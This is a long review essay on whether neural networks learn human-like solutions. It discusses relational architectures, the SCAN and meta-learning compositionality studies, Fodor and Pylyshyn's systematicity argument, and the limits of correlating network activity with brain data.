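In the first sequence, 50 is greater than 30, less than 90 and equal to itself, which gives weights of 1, 0 and 0.5. The two sequences share no numbers but have the same outputs. The entries of the three outputs add up to 0.5, 2.5 and 1.5, which is enough to sort the items. If the values were the numbers themselves, with the same weights, the third output would be 55 for the first sequence and 40.5 for the second.

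Altabaa and colleagues proved that a single Abstractor layer can approximate any continuous function of an item's relations with the other items. The proof concerns what the layer can represent, so they ran experiments to test how efficiently it learns. In one, networks learned to sort sequences of ten objects, each represented by a random-looking vector. The Abstractor needed far fewer examples than a transformer of similar size. It also needed far fewer than an otherwise identical network that used ordinary attention instead of relational attention. This second comparison is good evidence that the symbols made the difference, at least on a task where only order matters.

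### Algorithmic alignment

Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, offer a more general explanation of efficient learning. Graph networks do better than fully connected networks on reasoning tasks, but Xu, Li and colleagues show that for any graph network, some fully connected network can represent all the same functions. The difference must therefore lie in learning. They propose that a network learns a procedure from fewer examples when its modules match the procedure's steps, which they call algorithmic alignment.

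Finding the shortest path through a graph is their main example. The Bellman-Ford algorithm stores the shortest distance found so far from the start to each node, and updates all the distances in rounds:

distanceₖ(u) = minᵥ [distanceₖ₋₁(v) + cost(v, u)]

Suppose a road map has four places. The road from S to A has length 4, S to B has length 1, B to A has length 2, and A to C has length 1. Staying in place costs nothing. Starting from S, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

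- In round 1, A gets a distance of 4 and B a distance of 1. The algorithm has not yet reached C.
- In round 2, the route through B lowers A's distance to 1 + 2 = 3, and C gets 4 + 1 = 5.
- In round 3, the new route to A lowers C's distance to 3 + 1 = 4.

Message passing in a graph network has the same structure. The module that builds messages only has to learn to add a road's length to a distance, and the network reuses it for every road. The step that combines messages has to find the minimum, which a network can approximate by adding up its messages, because −log Σ e⁻ˣ is close to the smallest x when the others are clearly larger. A fully connected network would have to learn the whole loop.

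For the formal definition, suppose a network has n modules and carries out the procedure correctly when module i computes the function fᵢ. Let C(fᵢ) be the number of examples needed to learn fᵢ to a chosen accuracy with a chosen probability. The network aligns with the procedure at level M if

n · maxᵢ C(fᵢ) ≤ M

A smaller M means better alignment. For example, two modules that each need at most 500 examples give M = 1,000. Xu and colleagues prove that M examples are enough to learn the whole procedure, with an error larger only by a constant factor. But the proof assumes that the modules learn one after another, each from the correct answers to its own step. Ordinary training uses only the final answer, so the theorem does not apply to it.

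The experiments used ordinary training and mostly agreed with the theory. In a game based on shortest paths, graph networks solved 94% of new cases with four rounds of message passing and 95% with seven. Networks with fewer rounds, or without message passing, fitted the training examples but did not generalise well. Xu and colleagues expect the same for dynamic programming in general, a large family of methods that solve a problem by combining solutions to smaller ones. But according to *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers* (2022), they demonstrated the match for only one such algorithm, Bellman-Ford.

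Another of their experiments shows that the format of the data can substitute for a suitable architecture. A fully connected network had to find the difference in value between the most and least valuable items in a set. It was right only 9% of the time, but reached perfect accuracy when the researchers sorted the items by value first.

Algorithmic alignment also doesn't show which algorithm a network has learned. Bellman-Ford needed seven rounds for the problems in the game, so the four-round networks can't have followed it step by step. Xu and colleagues suggest that these networks align with a faster version. Neither version is meant as a theory of how people find routes, so these results don't show whether the networks find routes the way people do.

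### Relational attention in language models

Most of the evidence for the bottleneck comes from artificial tasks in which only relations matter. Language also requires information about the words themselves. *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures* (Altabaa and Lafferty, 2024) therefore combines ordinary and relational attention heads in a Dual Attention Transformer. The relational heads select items in the usual way, but retrieve a symbol that identifies the selected item and a list of comparisons with it. The network learned relational puzzles from less data than a transformer needed. It also recognised small photographs more accurately (89.7% against 86.4% on one standard test), despite having fewer parameters.

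In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) tested a version of this design in a competition for language models trained on limited text. They trained networks on 10 million words from sources such as child-directed speech, subtitles and books. On a test of whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, the best dual-attention network scored 70.7% and the best standard transformer 68.2%. Having some relational heads helped, but replacing more than half of the ordinary heads with them lowered the grammar scores.

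The researchers also tested how well each network's estimate of how improbable each word was predicted people's reading times, eye movements and brain responses. The standard transformers did slightly better, even though the relational networks had learned more grammar from the same text. The fit to human reading improved when the researchers changed the training objective to encourage the networks to compress what they had read into a running summary, as people are thought to do. The comparison between the two kinds of network is the most direct evidence that a network can learn more efficiently without matching people more closely, although the difference was small and the reading data covered only 205 sentences. The two kinds also differed in ways other than their attention, including how the researchers set their initial connection strengths.

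Other recent work uses "relational" in Battaglia and colleagues' sense, to describe limits on which items exchange information. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) ranks types of attention by their relational bias. *Relational Transformer* (2025) describes a network for databases that uses masks to block attention between chosen items. Some of its layers allow an entry to attend only to its own column, or only to its own row and the rows it links to. The network is designed to improve prediction, and its relations come from the database.

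A relational solution may not require a relational architecture. Yang and colleagues found attention heads in an ordinary language model that work much like an Abstractor, although nobody had built one in. This suggests that relational solutions are useful enough to emerge from training on enough text without a special architecture, which weakens the claim that such an architecture produces them.

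### Evidence that people share the bias

Supporters also argue, partly from comparisons with other animals, that human thinking shows signs of a built-in preference for relations. In relational match-to-sample, someone who sees a pair of identical shapes must choose another identical pair over a pair of different shapes. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), humans and chimpanzees succeed at this, while other primates have not. *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought* (2025) cites a 2008 review that says humans differ from other apes in a more demanding ability, reasoning from the roles that objects fill regardless of what the objects are like. These species differences don't show that a relational architecture is the cause, though. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* also describes a neural network that generalised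 on a similar task without any special relational machinery.

Children's speed of learning is another argument for this view. Webb and colleagues note that young children typically learn relational tasks from fewer than about 20 examples, while standard networks need thousands. The ESBN can learn from as few as four. But children have years of experience before the task and the networks had none, so the comparison can't show whether children learn quickly because of a built-in bias or because of earlier learning. Brasoveanu and colleagues also cite the 1999 finding that infants learn ABA patterns, but later studies failed to replicate it.

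The most detailed developmental evidence concerns counting. Psychologists ask children to hand over a certain number of objects. Children first learn to give one, then two, then three, and at around five they seem to grasp the principle and can soon give any number they can count to. Dulberg, Webb and Cohen (2021), in *Modelling the development of counting with memory-augmented neural networks*, trained networks on a version of this task by rewarding correct answers. Each network also received the output of a separate module that could already produce the number sequence up to 15. They trained 30 networks of each type on requests for one to ten objects. All 30 ESBNs reached 66% accuracy on every number, as did 25 of the standard recurrent networks but only 3 of the transformers.

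The ESBNs also sped up after the first few numbers, as children do, and could often give 11 to 15 objects without having practised those numbers. Webb and colleagues explain that the ESBN learned to stop when the current count matched the requested number, a rule that works for any number. The ESBNs therefore resembled children in the course of their learning as well as in accuracy. The evidence calls for caution, however. The transformers had only one layer. A simpler network did even better than the ESBN when it received only the similarity between the current count and the target, so comparing the two numbers may matter more than the memory that binds roles to items. Psychologists also disagree about whether children really make a sudden discovery at this point.

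Limits on human memory could also reflect how people represent things. People can keep only three or four coloured squares in mind at once. In *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland, Webb and colleagues explain this limit as a drawback of compositionality. With ten colours and ten locations, a system that represents colour and location separately needs only 20 codes, while one with a code for every combination needs 100. But with separate codes, a blue square on the left and a blue square on the right share the code for blue, so they are easier to confuse. Frankland and colleagues built a network that uses separate codes and temporarily links each colour to its location. Its performance dropped sharply at about three items, much like that of people.

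This is a good example of a principled resemblance, because the same property would explain both a human strength and a human weakness. But it supports shared codes more than a relational bottleneck, and Frankland and colleagues think the same trade-off affects other machine learning systems that generalise well. The cause of the human limit is also disputed. Sathe, Pavlick and Frank investigate whether it comes partly from the difficulty of learning to manage memory in *Learning imposes a bottleneck beyond anatomical constraints*.

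People often reason better about familiar situations than about abstract problems with the same structure. A strict bottleneck, which lets only relations reach the reasoning system, would also not produce this difference. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a graded bottleneck that lets some information about the items through. That would match human reasoning better, but it could be made to fit almost any effect of content unless the theory also predicts how much information gets through.

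## The view that training experience matters more than architecture

Training can give a network an inductive bias that its architecture lacks. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, give the example of a network that learns many visual categories, each from a few labelled pictures. If the categories are always based on shape, the network should learn to expect the next one to be based on shape too. The same network should learn to expect colour to matter if it is trained on categories based on colour. On this view, people and networks can combine familiar parts in new ways because they have practised doing so.

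### The SCAN tests

The recent debate began with a failure. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands, each paired with the actions that carry it out:

- "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP.
- "turn left twice" becomes LTURN LTURN.
- "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK.

They trained recurrent networks in 180 configurations, half of them with attention, and held back different commands for the test.

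| Commands held back | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random 20% | 99.8% |
| Commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Every command that combines "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| Every command that combines "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

In the "jump" test, the networks were trained many times on "jump" by itself, and on "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. Someone who knows what "walk twice" means and then learns "jump" can jump twice straight away. The networks could not do this, and attention did not help. They did much better with "turn left" because the action LTURN also appears in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP had only appeared alone.

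The network seems to have failed because it hadn't learned that "jump" was the same kind of word as "run" and "look". On a scale where 1 means identical, its internal activity for "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to that for "look", but "jump" reached only 0.15 with its nearest neighbour. The network also needed extra examples that someone who had grasped the rule would not. When Lake and Baroni added 8 commands combining "jump" with other words to the training set, accuracy on the rest rose to 38%, and with 32 it reached 88%.

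Researchers disagreed about how much the tests proved. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), convolutional networks later did better than recurrent ones, but their errors weren't systematic, so they hadn't fully mastered any of the rules either.

Lake and Baroni had suggested two remedies: adding structure to the network and training it to learn new tasks. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) tried the first. In such networks, one processing stream chooses which word to attend to at each step, and another translates that word into an action. For "jump twice", the network can reuse the pattern of attention it learned from "walk twice" and translate "jump" as it always has. Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in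 *From Frege to ChatGPT*, report that one such network reached 78.4% on the "jump" test and a similar one reached 98.8%.

### A new language in every episode

The other remedy is to change the training and keep the architecture. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained an ordinary transformer on a series of small invented languages. They call the method meta-learning for compositionality. Meta-learning means learning how to learn by practising on many related tasks.

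Each language makes up one training episode. The network receives some study examples, which pair instructions with their meanings, and must answer new instructions in the same language. Let θ be the network's connection strengths, x an instruction, y its correct answer and S the study examples. Ordinary training adjusts θ to minimise

−Σ log p(y | x; θ)

while meta-learning minimises

−Σ log p(y | x, S; θ)

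In ordinary training, the meaning of every word has to be stored in θ, but in meta-learning a word can mean something different in each episode, so the network can only find its meaning in S. θ can then usefully store only a way of working out meanings and combining them.

A program generates the languages at random. In each language, four words stand for coloured discs and three others are functions, which repeat or rearrange the meanings of the words next to them. The program sets whether each function takes one argument or two and which random arrangement of them it returns. Lake and Baroni generated 100,000 such episodes. The transformer was small, with about 1.4 million parameters, and its connection strengths stayed fixed during the test.

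Here is a shortened episode that uses the functions from their experiment with people:

| Study example | Meaning |
|---|---|
| dax | RED |
| wif | GREEN |
| lug | BLUE |
| zup | YELLOW |
| wif fep | GREEN GREEN GREEN |
| wif blicket dax | GREEN RED GREEN |
| dax kiki lug | BLUE RED |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | BLUE GREEN RED GREEN |
| dax kiki wif fep | GREEN GREEN GREEN RED |

The query is "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". The word "zup" has only appeared alone, like "jump" in SCAN. The answer takes four steps:

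- "Fep" repeats the word before it three times, so "zup fep" is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW.
- "Blicket" puts the word before it on both sides of the word after it, so "dax blicket zup" is RED YELLOW RED.
- "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. The last two study examples show that it applies after the other functions.
- The answer is therefore YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW RED YELLOW RED.

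In the next episode "zup" might be a function and "fep" a colour, so memorising this answer would be useless.

### People and networks on the same task

Lake and Baroni gave 25 people 14 study examples and 10 queries in a language with these three functions. The examples stayed on the screen, so people didn't have to remember them. Participants answered correctly 80.7% of the time, although they had never practised the task.

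People's mistakes followed patterns. In one-to-one translation, a person gives one disc for each word, as if "fep" were the name of a colour. In other mistakes, people kept the word order where "kiki" should have reversed it, which would give RED YELLOW RED YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW for the query above.

The most systematic of the trained networks answered every query correctly when it gave its most probable answer. When Lake and Baroni instead sampled answers in proportion to the probabilities the network assigned them, it looked more like the participants:

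| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct answers longer than any in the study examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| One-to-one translations, as a share of all errors | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Preserved order, as a share of errors involving "kiki" | 23.3% | 13.8% |

Much of this likeness was deliberate. In a fifth of the training queries, Lake and Baroni replaced the correct answer with one produced by a human-like mistake, either translating one-to-one or applying a rule with its arguments possibly swapped. They chose the proportion to match the participants' accuracy. The network was therefore trained partly to reproduce human-like mistakes, so its errors are weak evidence that practice alone makes networks err as people do.

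A version trained only on correct answers is a better test of that. Lake and Baroni compared both versions with symbolic models, which received the correct grammar and applied it explicitly. They scored each model by the log-likelihood of people's answers, which is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigned to those answers. A score closer to zero is better, and they ignored differences of less than 8.

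| | Symbolic model | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only, plus random slips | −538.8 | −496.9 |
| Correct answers and human-like mistakes | −357.2 | −358.1 |

Adding the mistakes improved both kinds of model far more than replacing symbols with a network did, and with the mistakes both performed equally well. Without them, the network beat the symbolic model by 42 points, even though it had to work out the grammar from the study examples. This advantage suggests a modest resemblance to human behaviour that the network was not trained to have.

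The network did much better than the symbolic model in a second experiment, where 29 other people guessed the meanings of seven instructions without any examples. Most people gave one disc per word, kept the word order and gave different instructions different meanings. The network, trained on some participants' guesses, predicted the others' with a score of −693.1, while the symbolic model, which had those three preferences built in, scored −1,008.5. But the symbolic model could not learn other patterns from the participants, so the result mainly shows that the network was more flexible.

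The strongest evidence that practice matters comes from training the same architecture in different ways. When Lake and Baroni trained the transformer in the ordinary way on the 14 study examples, it answered none of the queries correctly in any of ten runs. On SCAN's "jump" test, the error rate was 99.27% with ordinary training and 0.22% with meta-learning. All of these networks had attention, so the failures show that it was not sufficient, but the comparisons don't show that it was unnecessary.

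For SCAN, Lake and Baroni created the episodes by shuffling the meanings of "jump", "run", "walk", "look", "left" and "right", while keeping the meanings of words such as "twice" fixed. This taught the network which words were interchangeable, something earlier networks had failed to learn for "jump". Lake and Baroni thus supplied through the data some of what other researchers had built into the architecture. The network still got all the longer SCAN commands wrong, and it also failed on new sentence structures in COGS, a test that requires translating English sentences into logical formulas.

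### Whether the network had practised the test

The main criticism is that the network was trained and tested on the same task and the same class of grammars, while people were new to the task. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), who make this point in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, examined the version trained only on correct answers, which Lake and Baroni had found to be the most systematic. They gave it 100 new instructions in the language from the human experiment and tried each one with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on 51 instructions, sometimes right on 24 and never right on 25.

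The query worked through above was one of its weak points. The network could handle "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep", but when "dax" replaced the first "zup", it gave the intended answer for only 46% of the assignments. Shuffling the study examples raised this to 64%. In the original order, accuracy ranged from 16% when the word that had appeared alone meant yellow to 62% when it meant green. A system that applies the rules should be equally accurate in all these cases.

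The most revealing tests changed the number of repetitions. In training, functions had produced results two to eight discs long. The network could learn a word that meant "repeat three times", but not one that meant "repeat nine times" or even "repeat once". When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules of length four, it couldn't reliably learn to repeat something four times, although it had trained on both shorter and longer rules. They did not test people on these variants, but it's hard to believe that an adult who understood "three times" and "five times" couldn't understand "four times".

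Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, examined the 200 episodes that Lake and Baroni had set aside to check the network during training. If one ignores the names of words and colours, 179 of them used a combination of functions that had already occurred in training. In the episode where the network did worst, it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice" and answered only 41% of queries correctly. Memorised combinations can't explain its success in the experiment with people, however, because Lake and Baroni had excluded the language used there from training, under any renaming of words and colours. Training had included each of that language's functions, but only in other combinations.

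Irie and Lake (2024) argue in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* that critics have underestimated networks, because ordinary training gives them neither a reason to acquire the skills they are said to lack nor practice at them. For example, networks often forget an old task when they learn a new one, but the usual training never penalises them for it. Irie and Lake report that networks forget much less if their training includes many sequences of tasks, with a test on all the tasks at the end of each sequence. By the same reasoning, it is unfair to train a network on words with fixed meanings and then expect it to cope with a new word.

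This is a good reason not to treat the SCAN failures as a limit on what networks can learn, but it doesn't explain why a network that has practised "three times" and "five times" can't manage "four times". Irie and Lake accept that a network trained in this way will probably not generalise to very different problems, as Lake and Baroni had said of theirs. The remaining disagreement is over whether human compositionality is also limited to what a person has practised. If it is, the network's limits are human-like in kind, although it reaches them much sooner. If it isn't, meta-learning leaves out something important. Controlled experiments that vary the diversity of training examples, vocabulary and rules can at least show how much further networks generalise with richer practice.

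### Two routes to the same ability

Russin and colleagues describe architecture and meta-learning as two ways of making a new problem resemble the ones a network was trained on. A network that separates structure from content breaks the new instruction "jump twice" into two problems it was trained on, what to do with "twice" and how to translate "jump". Meta-learning leaves the problem whole but trains the network on so many similar ones that learning a new word and combining it with others becomes routine.

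They also argue that language models get this kind of practice without anyone arranging it. A text may introduce a new term and then use it in fresh combinations, so predicting the next word sometimes requires learning the term on the spot. GPT-3, an early large language model whose training was not designed to teach compositionality, scored 16.7% on a version of SCAN with a few examples in its prompt. A prompt that led it through easier problems before the harder ones raised this to 99.7%. Some would take this dependence on the prompt as a sign of fragility, though people's performance also depends on how a task is explained.

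There is some evidence that different kinds of learner benefit from the same feature of their experience. In *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure*, Galke, Ram and Raviv (2024) compared adults, GPT-3.5 and 1,000 recurrent networks trained from scratch. Each learned one of ten invented languages for describing moving shapes. In the least structured languages, a shape could be "kuim" when it moved one way and "goom" when it moved another. In the most structured, the two names shared a part, as in "fest-ii" and "fest-ui". All three kinds of learner named new scenes more systematically when their language was more structured.

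The networks' names also became more like people's, but there are fewer sensible names for a new scene in a structured language, so any competent learners would tend to agree. The learners differed more in memory. People got 33% of the names they had studied at least partly wrong, while the recurrent networks got 14% wrong and GPT-3.5 got 7% wrong. The common benefit is a good candidate for a principled resemblance because it appeared in learners with very different architectures, but different algorithms could produce the same resemblance in behaviour.

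### Symbols as a description of the problem

Griffiths and colleagues use these results to reconsider what symbols explain about the mind. They rely on neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between three levels of explanation. The computational level covers the problem a system solves and the ideal solution, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses, and the implementation level covers how neurons or circuits carry them out. For the ABA puzzle, the computational explanation is that the answer must repeat the first syllable. This doesn't specify whether the solver binds syllables to variables or copies from two places back.

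Their argument runs as follows:

- Psychologists inferred that the mind manipulates symbols because people combine ideas systematically, produce new sentences and learn from few examples.
- Neural networks without built-in symbols now do these things too.
- The behaviour therefore no longer shows that people use symbols at the algorithmic level.
- The networks acquired these abilities by training on the products of symbolic systems, such as language, mathematics and computer code. Symbolic systems therefore still describe the problem that both people and networks have to solve.

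On this account, grammar and logic describe what people approximate, and neural networks may describe how they do it. Griffiths and colleagues think this would also explain why people are not perfectly systematic. For example, both people and language models are more likely to rate an argument as valid if its conclusion is believable, which a pure logic engine would not do.

The third step is sound, but it only removes a reason for believing in mental symbols. It gives no direct evidence that people solve problems the way networks do. A network might also have learned to manipulate symbols internally, as Yang and colleagues' work on Llama3-70B suggests, in which case symbols would be part of the algorithm. Griffiths and colleagues recognise this and call for more research on how networks work inside. Goodale and Mascarenhas also object that Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 challenge was to explain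 why human thought is systematic, so a network that merely behaves systematically would not meet it. An account based on practice could meet it only by showing that ordinary human experience reliably produces systematic thinkers.

### How much experience people need

That is difficult to show with today's language models, because they have far more language experience than any child. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that people learn language from about 10 million to 100 million words, while large models train on trillions. One trillion words is 10,000 to 100,000 times as much text as a person needs. The invented languages pose a similar problem on a smaller scale. Lake and Baroni's participants had a lifetime of other experience before they studied 14 examples for a few minutes, whereas the network was trained only on 100,000 such languages.

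Training on child-sized data has so far produced much weaker results. In their 2025 review, Griffiths and colleagues report that networks trained on about as much text as a child encounters, or on video recorded from a child's point of view, do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. Brasoveanu and colleagues also got weak results from networks trained on 10 million words. Even the best of these networks often scored ungrammatical sentences above grammatical ones. Relational attention helped only a little, so the better architecture did not make up for the small amount of data.

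Supporters of the training view can reply that a child's experience differs from a model's in kind as well as amount. Children often have to use a new word as soon as they hear it, and other people respond to what they say. This might give them practice like that of meta-learning, in a more concentrated form than written text does. Irie and Lake know of no successful meta-learning model trained on experience that resembles a child's in content and quantity, so the idea remains untested.

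If people learn to be compositional through practice, older children should be better at it than younger ones. Russin and colleagues cite studies in which children get better with age at combining rules and learning new words. But children's brains also mature over this time, and the parts that support working memory and attention develop especially late, so the improvement could come from practice, maturation or both. Russin and colleagues think both may matter, and that the brain's architecture may let children learn from far less experience than a transformer needs.

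## The view that the resemblance is superficial

Sceptics accept that trained networks often give the same answers as people, but doubt that the networks reach them in the same way. Their best-known argument is decades older than the transformer and concerns what a theory of the mind has to explain, so it doesn't depend on networks failing any particular test.

### Dogs chase cats, cats chase dogs

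Anyone who can think that dogs chase cats can also think that cats chase dogs. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), treated this systematicity as a basic fact about thought. They contrasted it with learning a language from a phrase book, where a learner can know one sentence but not know how to say a closely related one. They called a mind made up of such unrelated abilities "punctate" and held that no such minds exist.

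Their explanation was that the mind has a classical architecture, which builds representations from parts and processes them according to how the parts fit together. The argument runs as follows:

- Suppose the thought that dogs chase cats has separate parts for dogs, chasing and cats, and a general rule combines parts of these types. The same parts and the same rule then also produce the thought that cats chase dogs.
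- Suppose instead that each thought is a single unit without parts. Having one thought then implies nothing about having the other.
- People's thoughts do come in related groups, so mental representations have parts.

The neural networks of the 1980s seemed to fit the second description. Ten animals give 90 thoughts of the form "X chases Y", or 45 pairs such as dogs chasing cats and cats chasing dogs. A classical system can form all 90 from ten names, one verb and one rule. A network with one unit per thought could contain any selection of them. For each pair it could have both thoughts, neither, only the first or only the second, and it is systematic only if it has both or neither. That holds for all 45 pairs in just one selection in 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion. A mind built this way could therefore be systematic, but its design wouldn't make that likely.

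Fodor and Pylyshyn showed that giving the network units for roles, such as "dogs as chaser" and "cats as chased", still leaves the problem of variable binding when someone has two thoughts at once. "Dogs chase cats and owls hunt mice" and "Dogs chase mice and owls hunt cats" would activate the same units, those for dogs and owls as agents, cats and mice as targets, and the two verbs. More specific units, such as "dogs as chaser of cats", would remove the confusion, but the network would need roughly as many units as there are sentences.

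They made the same argument about reasoning. Someone who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer it from "P and Q". As an absurd example, they imagined a mind that could do this with three or five statements but not with two or four. Goodale and Mascarenhas's network had a somewhat similar gap, since it could not reliably learn "four times".

### What the argument still establishes

Attention and graph networks supply some of what Fodor and Pylyshyn thought neural networks lacked. They pointed out that an arrow in a network diagram means only that one unit affects another, not that the two stand in a grammatical or logical relation. The edges of a graph neural network can represent such relations, and attention sets new connections for each input. They also argued that a conventional computer can run the same program with more memory, whereas a network needs extra units, which make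 it a different machine. A transformer uses the same learned weights whether its input is ten words or a thousand.

Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that the argument had misdescribed its target. They said researchers had already tried many times to represent structure in neural networks, so structured representation could not be the main point of disagreement.

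But the central claim still holds despite these changes, because the newer architectures also allow unsystematic minds. Lake and Baroni's transformer, for example, passed SCAN's "jump" test only after meta-learning. Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated the reply that networks can be systematic, and answered that building or selecting systematic networks isn't enough, because a theory must also specify a mechanism that makes minds systematic in general.

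Training could be that mechanism, but they would have doubted that training on language is enough. They were prepared to bet that animals are systematic too, though they reported no experiments that tested this. For example, they did not expect to find an animal that could learn to choose a picture in which a square is larger than a triangle, but could never learn to choose one in which the triangle is larger. If they were right, practice with language can't be the only source of systematicity.

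In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin describes the challenge as a dilemma. A network theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, but one that explains it by implementing a language of thought, an internal system of structured symbols, is no alternative to the classical theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves accepted that a network could implement a classical system, much as a computer's circuits implement a program.

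The second possibility would weaken the case for replacing symbols with networks, but it would support the idea that networks reach human-like solutions. If human thought is classical and a trained network comes to implement a classical system, the two could share an algorithm. The argument therefore counts against a deep resemblance only when a network's systematic behaviour comes from something else, such as a large collection of learned patterns. Such a network should fail on cases that its patterns don't cover.

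Classical architecture also guarantees less than the argument implies. A system of symbols and rules could have one category of nouns for subjects and another for objects, with "dogs" only in the first and "cats" only in the second. It could then represent dogs chasing cats but not cats chasing dogs. Fodor and Pylyshyn cite evidence that children never go through a stage with such separate categories, but this fact about children does not follow from the use of symbols. Both theories therefore have to explain how learners arrive at the right categories. This is easier for the classical theory, because once a word is in the right category, every rule for that category applies to it.

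### From a successful prediction to a shared mechanism

A second sceptical argument is about evidence. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, analyse a pattern of reasoning that they find in much of the research comparing networks with brains:

- If a model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity, it does what humans do.
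- This model correlates with human behaviour or brain activity.
- Therefore, this model does what humans do.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but Guest and Martin think that nobody really believes the first premise. Researchers can defend the reverse, that a model which does what humans do will correlate with human data. With that premise, the argument commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Similarly, a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because someone may have washed the street.

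Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks that show the same time, one running on cogs and the other on a microchip. Nobody could learn how the clock with cogs works by opening the one with the microchip. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

Critics also object that researchers treat networks' successes and failures differently. A change to a photograph too small for people to see can make a network label a panda as a gibbon. If a correlation with human data showed that a network does what people do, failures like this should show that it doesn't. Researchers usually conclude that the network needs a better design or different training.

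The logical point is correct, but it applies to all of science. Theories predict data, and no amount of data strictly entails a theory. Guest and Martin acknowledge that inference to the best explanation has the same form as the fallacy, and recommend it where researchers have good explanations to choose from. Evidence can make a shared mechanism more probable without proving it, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

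odds after the match = odds before × P(match if the mechanism is shared) / P(match if the mechanisms differ)

A successful prediction can be nearly worthless or quite strong evidence of a shared mechanism, depending on how easily different mechanisms could have produced the same match. Suppose the initial probability of a shared mechanism is 20%, and a shared mechanism would produce the match 90% of the time. If different mechanisms would produce it 80% of the time, the probability of a shared mechanism rises only to 22%. If they would produce it 10% of the time, the probability rises to 69%.

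Two clocks that both show the right time provide almost no evidence of a shared mechanism, because any working clock would show it. If both stop after a week without winding, that is much better evidence. Similarly, a person and a network both answering "dax" to "dax um wug ?" is more informative than both answering "dax" to "dax wug ?", because the filler rules out simple copying.

Some scientists recommend a stricter rule, which Rushing (2024) states in terms of probabilities in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*. Under this rule, behaviour is evidence of a cognitive capability only if the system has some theoretical feature that justifies the inference. For any system without the feature, the two probabilities in the formula above would be equal. The rule seems too strict, because a very unusual pattern of errors shared by a person and a network would need an explanation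 even if nobody yet had a theory of why they shared it.

### Confounded predictions in vision

Research on vision suggests that different networks can easily match brain activity. According to the 2020 review by Saxe and colleagues, the best networks explained 60% of the variance in IT neurons' responses, and networks that were substantially worse at classifying images explained only about 5% less. In most visual regions, trained networks predicted human brain scans only about 5 to 10% better than networks with random connection strengths.

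These figures count against the claim that a difficult task forces networks and brains towards the same solution, since networks that had not solved the task predicted brain activity nearly as well as those that had. They count less against the claim that architecture matters, because an untrained convolutional network still has convolution and hierarchy.

The behavioural evidence was less favourable. Saxe and colleagues describe a study in which networks confused objects that people and macaques easily told apart, such as dogs and guitars. People and macaques also tended to confuse the same individual images, while the networks confused different ones. By the reasoning above, these error patterns are better evidence about mechanism than overall accuracy is, because many kinds of visual system can get the easy images right.

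In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued more broadly that high scores for predicting brain activity or human errors often don't show which image features produced the success. Many features occur together in ordinary photographs, so a network can predict brain activity by using a feature that the brain ignores.

For example, suppose a neuron responds to the shape of a cat and a network unit responds to the texture of fur. In photographs of cats and elephants, cat shapes always come with fur, so the unit predicts the neuron perfectly. If we add artificial images of cats with elephant skin and elephants with fur, so that all four kinds of image are equally common, the correlation between the unit and the neuron falls to zero. The unit predicted the neuron only because shape and texture were confounded in the photographs. Saxe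 and colleagues had raised a similar worry about representational similarity analysis, where agreement may come mainly from faces looking like other faces or from the difference between animate and inanimate things.

Psychologists avoid confounds by changing one feature at a time. Bowers and colleagues concluded that networks explain almost none of the findings from such experiments, and that modellers should concentrate on explaining them instead of competing for the best overall predictions.

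The journal published their article with many replies. James DiCarlo and colleagues objected that it dismissed the leading models of vision without offering a better one, and recommended adding more tests to public benchmarks. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses rather than a single hypothesis, so the failure of some networks doesn't refute the approach. Katherine Hermann and colleagues proposed training networks on more human-like tasks before judging them.

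DiCarlo and colleagues are right that an imperfect model can still be the best available, but being the best predictor doesn't remove a confound. Adding tests helps only if the new tests separate features that varied together in the old ones. Golan and colleagues' reply is also fair, but if researchers can always replace a failed network with another, the success of some network is less surprising and so is weaker evidence.

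Later comparisons have not restored the simple link between better vision and a better match to the brain. In 2024, Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf compared more than 600 networks trained under controlled conditions. As networks grew larger, their match to human behaviour kept improving, but their match to neural activity levelled off. This suggests that scale alone will not close the remaining gap, and that networks can behave more like humans without representing objects more like the brain does, even in object recognition, the field's most successful example. Confounds also affect attempts to predict brain activity from language models.

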